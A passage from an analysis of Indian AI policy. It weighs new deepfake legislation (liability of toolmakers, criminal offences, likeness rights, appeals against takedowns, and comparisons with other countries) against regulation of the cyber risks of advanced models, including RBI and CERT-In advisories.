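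If other courts apply this reasoning to image and voice generators, the companies behind them will have no safe harbour for what their tools make, because the Act's definition of an originator excludes intermediaries. A victim could then sue such a company directly if some other law covered the harm. But the company will not have to label or block synthetically generated information (SGI), because those duties bind only intermediaries. The government, however, seems to assume that some generators are intermediaries, since it said in the reply to Tewari that intermediaries must stop users from generating unlawful SGI.

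### Duties on the companies that make the tools

A new Act could remove this uncertainty by naming the developers and operators of generative tools and giving them their own duties. It could require them to mark realistic output, refuse requests to undress real people and handle complaints from India. The Calcutta court asked for a similar law. It wanted Parliament to divide liability between developers and users according to their control over the system, rather than rely on government advisories alone.

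DSK Legal's *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects* uses the Grok episode to make a similar argument. The law firm rejects xAI's description of Grok as a neutral tool, because the output depends on the training data, the model's design and its safeguards as well as the user's request. This is convincing for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can restrict it for everyone at once, as Grok's operators did in January.

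The case for duties on toolmakers is less convincing for a model that people download and run themselves, because the developer can't withdraw it or see what they make with it. The law would also struggle to reach an anonymous operator, such as whoever runs the Telegram bot for sexual images that Decode and Tattle found. The main objection to such duties is therefore that they would bind the companies most willing to cooperate but miss many of the tools that abusers prefer.

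China's labelling rules require app stores to ask whether an app generates AI content and, if so, to check its labelling before listing it. An Indian law could use app stores in the same way to reach the makers of face-swapping apps, many of whom have no office in India. This would be only a partial solution, because it would not affect software that people download from ordinary websites.

### A crime of making or sharing harmful deepfakes

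Several members of Parliament have proposed their own deepfake bills. Shrikant Shinde of Shiv Sena, a party in the ruling coalition, introduced the Regulation of Deepfake Bill in the lower house on 5 December 2025. It would require consent for synthetic content, punish violations, and set up a national task force and a fund, according to PTI's *Bill to regulate deepfakes tabled in Lok Sabha* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Regulation of Deepfake Bill (No. 193 of 2024)* reports that the bill applies to intermediaries. The official record, Parliament of India's *The Regulation of Deepfake Bill, 2024*, states that the bill's purpose is to regulate the creation and use of deepfake technology.

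On the same day, a member introduced a narrower bill in the upper house to amend the IT Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending Information Technology Act (No. 16 of 2025)*, the bill would punish making or distributing harmful deepfakes with up to a year in prison or a fine of up to ₹100,000. Platforms would have to provide a complaints process for people to use before legal action begins, and a committee of experts would review complaints and protect free speech.

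In August 2026 an MP from the governing BJP planned another bill, with penalties for misusing deepfakes, according to Hindustan Times' *BJP MP to propose bills seeking age checks for children* (2026). The bill was probably not introduced. Hindustan Times' *Children under 13 could be barred from making accounts on social media* (2026) reports that adjournments on 7 August kept two private members' bills from being introduced, including Baijayant Panda's bill on children's accounts.

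None of these bills is likely to become law. Parliament has passed only 14 private members' bills since independence, the last in 1970. They are more useful as drafts the government could borrow from. CyberPeace's *How Should Deepfakes Be Regulated in India?* praises Shinde's bill for combining prior consent with penalties, technical preparation and public education. But a strict consent rule would seriously restrict satire. Unless the bill made an exception, a comedian would need a minister's permission to make a realistic fake speech mocking the minister.

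Shroff, Menon and Sylvester (2025), lawyers at Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, oppose a law specific to deepfakes. They argue that the IT Act and the criminal code already punish impersonation fraud and the sharing of intimate images without consent, and that election law deals with electoral misinformation. They want better enforcement of these laws and more targeted regulation.

They are right about fraud, because Section 66D of the IT Act already allows up to three years in prison for cheating by impersonation with a computer, three times the maximum in the upper house bill. The bill's shorter sentence could also slow the police, who generally need a magistrate's order to investigate an offence that carries less than three years, unless the law creating the offence provides otherwise.

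Existing law covers sexual images less completely. Sections 67 and 67A of the IT Act punish people who publish or transmit obscene or sexually explicit material, but not those who only make it. A man who creates a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his phone has not clearly committed either offence. Some of the Grok pictures were public but showed women in bikinis, so they may not count as obscene.

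A narrow offence could close both gaps by covering non-consensual, realistic sexualised images of a real person. Legislators disagree about how far such an offence should go. Britain legislated in 2025 to criminalise creating a fake intimate image of an adult, while the American law punishes people who publish one or threaten to.

The strongest objection to a new offence is that it wouldn't fix weak policing. Police turn few cybercrime complaints into criminal investigations, and the Babydoll Archi case moved slowly even after an arrest under existing law. A clearer offence might make officers more willing to register complaints, but it wouldn't give them forensic tools or staff.

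### A civil right over one's face and voice

Suppose a shop clones a teacher's voice for an advertisement. The recording isn't obscene or defamatory, and nobody loses money, so she may have no obvious claim. A civil right over her likeness would let her sue the shop for using her voice without permission.

No Indian statute gives people this right, but courts have developed part of it. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred the misuse of the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice, including with AI. In 2024 the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh from voice clones. These orders rest largely on the commercial value of fame, and the teacher isn't famous. India Briefing's *Deepfake Governance in India* (2026) warns companies about legal risks under consumer protection and intellectual property law, but those laws would do little to help her.

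Privacy is a better legal basis for claims by ordinary people. On 2 July 2026 the Madras High Court told police to investigate promptly after someone altered and circulated images of an Indian woman living in Singapore. According to Nadkarni, the court treated this as a violation of her constitutional rights to bodily privacy and dignity. The ruling is a useful precedent, but a statute could also set compensation and specify what a victim has to prove.

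India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which takes full effect in May 2027, will help only partly against deepfakes. It limits how companies use people's data but doesn't cover data that people have made public themselves, so a tool that copies a face from an open Instagram profile may fall outside it.

The main objection is that powerful people would use the right most, because they can afford lawyers. Some would sue over parody. A statute would need an express exception for satire, news reporting and criticism, and even then a comedian might delete a lawful clip to avoid the cost of a case. The right would also do little for victims who can't identify who made the deepfake, or for savers who lost money to a deepfake of someone else.

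### A removal procedure with notice and appeal

India already has rules requiring very fast removal, so a new Act would mainly add protection for people whose posts are removed. Parliament could give authors throughout India a right to see official notices, set a deadline for restoring posts that platforms removed by mistake, and settle the disputed legal basis of the notices.

An Act could also set different procedures for different content. A platform might have to remove a sexual image within two hours and hear objections afterwards. It might have two days to act on a disputed recording of a politician, and the author could see the notice and reply in that time. An independent body would then decide any appeal by a fixed date.

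The government would probably object that two days is far too long to leave a forged call to riot online. A faster procedure for urgent cases would solve that problem, but officials might then call every notice urgent. An Act could discourage this by requiring a judge or the appeal body to review each urgent removal soon afterwards.

Appeals would also need staff. If authors appealed against 1% of the 298,000 web addresses that officials sent to platforms between March and July 2026, the body would receive around 20 cases a day, which is manageable. But appeals against 1% of the 5.44 million items that Meta restricted in the first half of the year would add about 300 a day.

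This option needs a new Act less than the others do, because MeitY could write a duty to notify authors into Rule 3(1)(d) now. An Act would protect authors better because the ministry could not remove the duty by amending its own rules.

### How other countries deal with deepfakes

Laws elsewhere differ mainly in whom they make responsible. The table compares India's rules with the main models that Parliament could borrow from.

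| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, IT Rules | Intermediaries | Court order or official notice; complaint by the person shown; AI-made uploads, for labelling | 3 hours after an order or notice; 2 hours after a complaint by the person shown | Loss of safe harbour, plus a small general penalty |
| United States, Take It Down Act | Platforms; people who publish intimate images | Request from the person shown; publication without consent | 48 hours for platforms | Just over $53,000 per violation for platforms; up to two years in prison for publishing images of adults, three for minors |
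| European Union, AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers and professional users | Making AI content or publishing a deepfake | Disclosure by the time people first see or hear it | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China, labelling measures | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Making or posting AI content | Label when it is made or posted | Penalties under other laws |
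| Denmark, 2025 proposal | Anyone who shares an imitation of a real person | Sharing without consent | None fixed | Removal and compensation |

The American law covers only intimate images, whether real or AI-made. Its criminal provisions took effect in May 2025, and platforms have had to meet the 48-hour limit since 19 May 2026. India's limit for the same images is far shorter. But a regulator can fine an American platform that ignores a request, while a victim in India usually has to rely on the platform's fear of losing safe harbour. The American law gives uploaders no formal way to contest a removal, so it is a poor model for the appeal procedure that critics want in India.

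The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. It doesn't cover purely personal use, and creative or satirical works need only a discreet notice. Companies that offer generative tools must also put machine-readable marks in the tools' output. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to give tools already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, and to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. Article 50 of the AI Act, which sets the disclosure and marking duties, has no procedure for removing deepfakes, and the EU leaves removal to other laws.

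China's measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are the closest to India's labelling rules, though they also cover text. They require platforms to match the label to the evidence. A platform must label a file as AI-made if the file carries a hidden mark, as possibly AI-made if only the user says it is, and as suspected AI-made if the platform merely finds traces of AI. India could adopt these graded labels without a new Act. They suit unreliable detectors because a platform that wrongly labels a genuine recording of a bribe as "suspected" does less damage than one that calls it AI-made.

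Denmark's proposal, published in July 2025, would use copyright law to let people stop others from sharing realistic imitations of their face, body or voice. It makes exceptions for satire and parody, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. It is the clearest model for a civil right, but like other civil claims, it would only work if someone finds the imitation and pursues the case.

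### The case for putting deepfakes first

Vaishnaw defends the focus on deepfakes by saying that people believe them and act on false information. A parliamentary committee also supports stronger laws, according to The Week's *Parliamentary panel backs stricter laws against deepfakes and AI misinformation* (2026). The committee said the law must keep pace with AI and asked for better coordination between ministries. But its support for new legislation is weaker than the headline suggests, because much of what it welcomed, such as requirements for labels and metadata, has been in force since February.

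The committee also wanted the government to examine licensing people who create AI content. Licensing would be a bad basis for a law. Anyone with a phone can now make a realistic video, and a fraudster faking a video of the finance minister would not apply for a licence. The burden would fall on honest creators, and the government could restrict their speech by refusing them licences.

The nature of the harm gives better reasons to start with deepfakes. Victims are often identifiable, and a woman depicted in a fake nude can show a court exactly which image she wants removed. Parliament can therefore define the wrong precisely and later judge whether the law worked, for example by measuring how long platforms take to remove such images. It would be much harder to show that a law had prevented a cyberattack.

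The government can also cite technical tools against deepfakes. According to Nadkarni, the IndiaAI Mission had selected three projects on deepfakes, among 13 that also cover subjects such as bias, privacy and explaining AI decisions. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (2026) overstated the number when it reported in July that officials had approved 13 projects for deepfake detection. Marks and signed metadata already work when toolmakers and platforms cooperate, so a law could build on them without waiting for better detectors.

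### The case against

The government's statements are the best evidence that deepfakes need a new law less than other risks do. In March 2026 Prasada called the IT Act and the IT Rules robust and fully capable of dealing with the misuse of social media, IANS (2026) reported. He was answering a question about obscene short videos, but the same framework covers deepfakes. Krishnan said in July that existing law had coped with early concerns about deepfakes, The Pioneer reported. The February amendment already requires labels, metadata and rapid removal.

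Shroff and colleagues, who prefer enforcing existing law to passing a new one, wrote before the amendment took effect. The amendment has since filled some of the legal gaps for platforms. Others remain, such as the status of toolmakers and the making of sexual images, but they are fairly narrow.

Advanced AI models are the main issue competing with deepfakes for Parliament's attention. On 26 April 2026 CERT-In, India's cybersecurity agency, issued a high-severity advisory about models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5. It warned that they could find software flaws, write code to exploit them and carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). The agency told organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours. Hindustan Times reported that MeitY has since cited developments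 in advanced models in connection with the delay to its consultation paper.

An attack that stopped a major payment system could do more damage than any single deepfake, because it could affect hundreds of millions of people in a day. *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), a column in Business Standard, describes advanced AI as a systemic risk and argues that India needs stronger ways to evaluate and oversee it.

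### What the Reserve Bank has done about advanced models

Financial regulators have acted faster than Parliament could. The Reserve Bank of India sent an advisory on AI-assisted cyber threats to commercial banks on 27 April and to non-bank payment operators on 1 June. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), a consultancy's summary, lists the advisory's main demands: banks should design their systems on the assumption that an attacker may already be inside, patch exposed software faster, rehearse their response to an attack, give AI agents only the access they need, and log what the agents do.

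In June, the Reserve Bank required banks to submit board-approved risk assessments with a dated action plan, Outlook Business reported. The insurance regulator had already told insurers to report on their defences by 22 May, according to The Mainstream's *RBI reviews AI cyber risks with banks amid rising security concerns* (2026).

On 30 June the central bank reported that a survey had identified AI-enabled attacks as the "most important near-term challenge" in cybersecurity. The survey also found that financial institutions had robust practices for testing their systems but needed better staff training and forensic preparation, according to Outlook Business. It ranked cyber threats to institutions but did not compare them with the harm that deepfakes do to the public, so it doesn't show which problem a law should put first.

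The Reserve Bank has also set rules for banks' own use of AI. It proposed them on 24 June (Reuters, *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks*, 2026) and issued the final guidance on 3 December. Banks remain responsible for the results of models they buy, and must arrange independent checks even if the seller has certified the product. A bank that buys software to spot faked faces in video identity checks would therefore need its own evidence that the software works. People must also be able to override an AI system or switch it off. The central bank said more requirements for AI may follow (EconoTimes, *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*, 2026).

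These measures show that the risk is serious, but they also weaken the case for a new law. The central bank already has strong powers over banks. Reserve Bank of India's *Payments Banks* (2026), which set out binding cybersecurity directions on 31 July, relies on banking statutes, one of them from 1934. The bank's deputy governor said in June that it was fully equipped to handle threats linked to Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*. In a speech on AI in banking, the Reserve Bank of India described the technology as something to be "responsibly harnessed". The bank did not ask Parliament for an AI law in any of these statements.

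The gap in regulation is outside finance, where a hospital or a small manufacturer has no regulator with the Reserve Bank's powers and expertise in this area. Banking law also doesn't let the Reserve Bank tell an AI developer how to test a model. A new Act could require developers to test for dangerous hacking abilities before offering a model in India, and to warn CERT-In about serious flaws they find. But the most capable models come from American companies, and an attacker abroad could use one without dealing with India's regulators. Advanced models may be more dangerous than deepfakes, but an Indian law could do less to limit that danger.

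### Does one subject have to come first?

Deepfakes and cyberattacks overlap more than the debate suggests. In their advisories, the Reserve Bank tells banks to strengthen their defences against deepfake impersonation, and CERT-In warns individuals about deepfake scams. A criminal might use AI to find a weakness in a bank's software and then clone a manager's voice to get a password. A new law could address both methods by placing duties on developers, such as putting safeguards in place, keeping records of serious incidents and having a contact in India.

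That is a good reason to base a general AI law on the duties of developers and operators, with deepfakes as one part. If deepfakes were at the centre, Parliament might focus mostly on platforms, which the February amendment already regulates heavily, and leave the makers of AI systems in the same uncertain position.

Parliament doesn't need to wait for that law to pass the most urgent deepfake provisions. It could amend the IT Act to punish making sexual images of real people without their consent, and to give authors notice of removals and a quick appeal. Neither change depends on what the next generation of AI models can do. A short bill would also let MPs debate satire and police powers in detail, which they might not do if the deepfake provisions were a few clauses in a much larger AI law.
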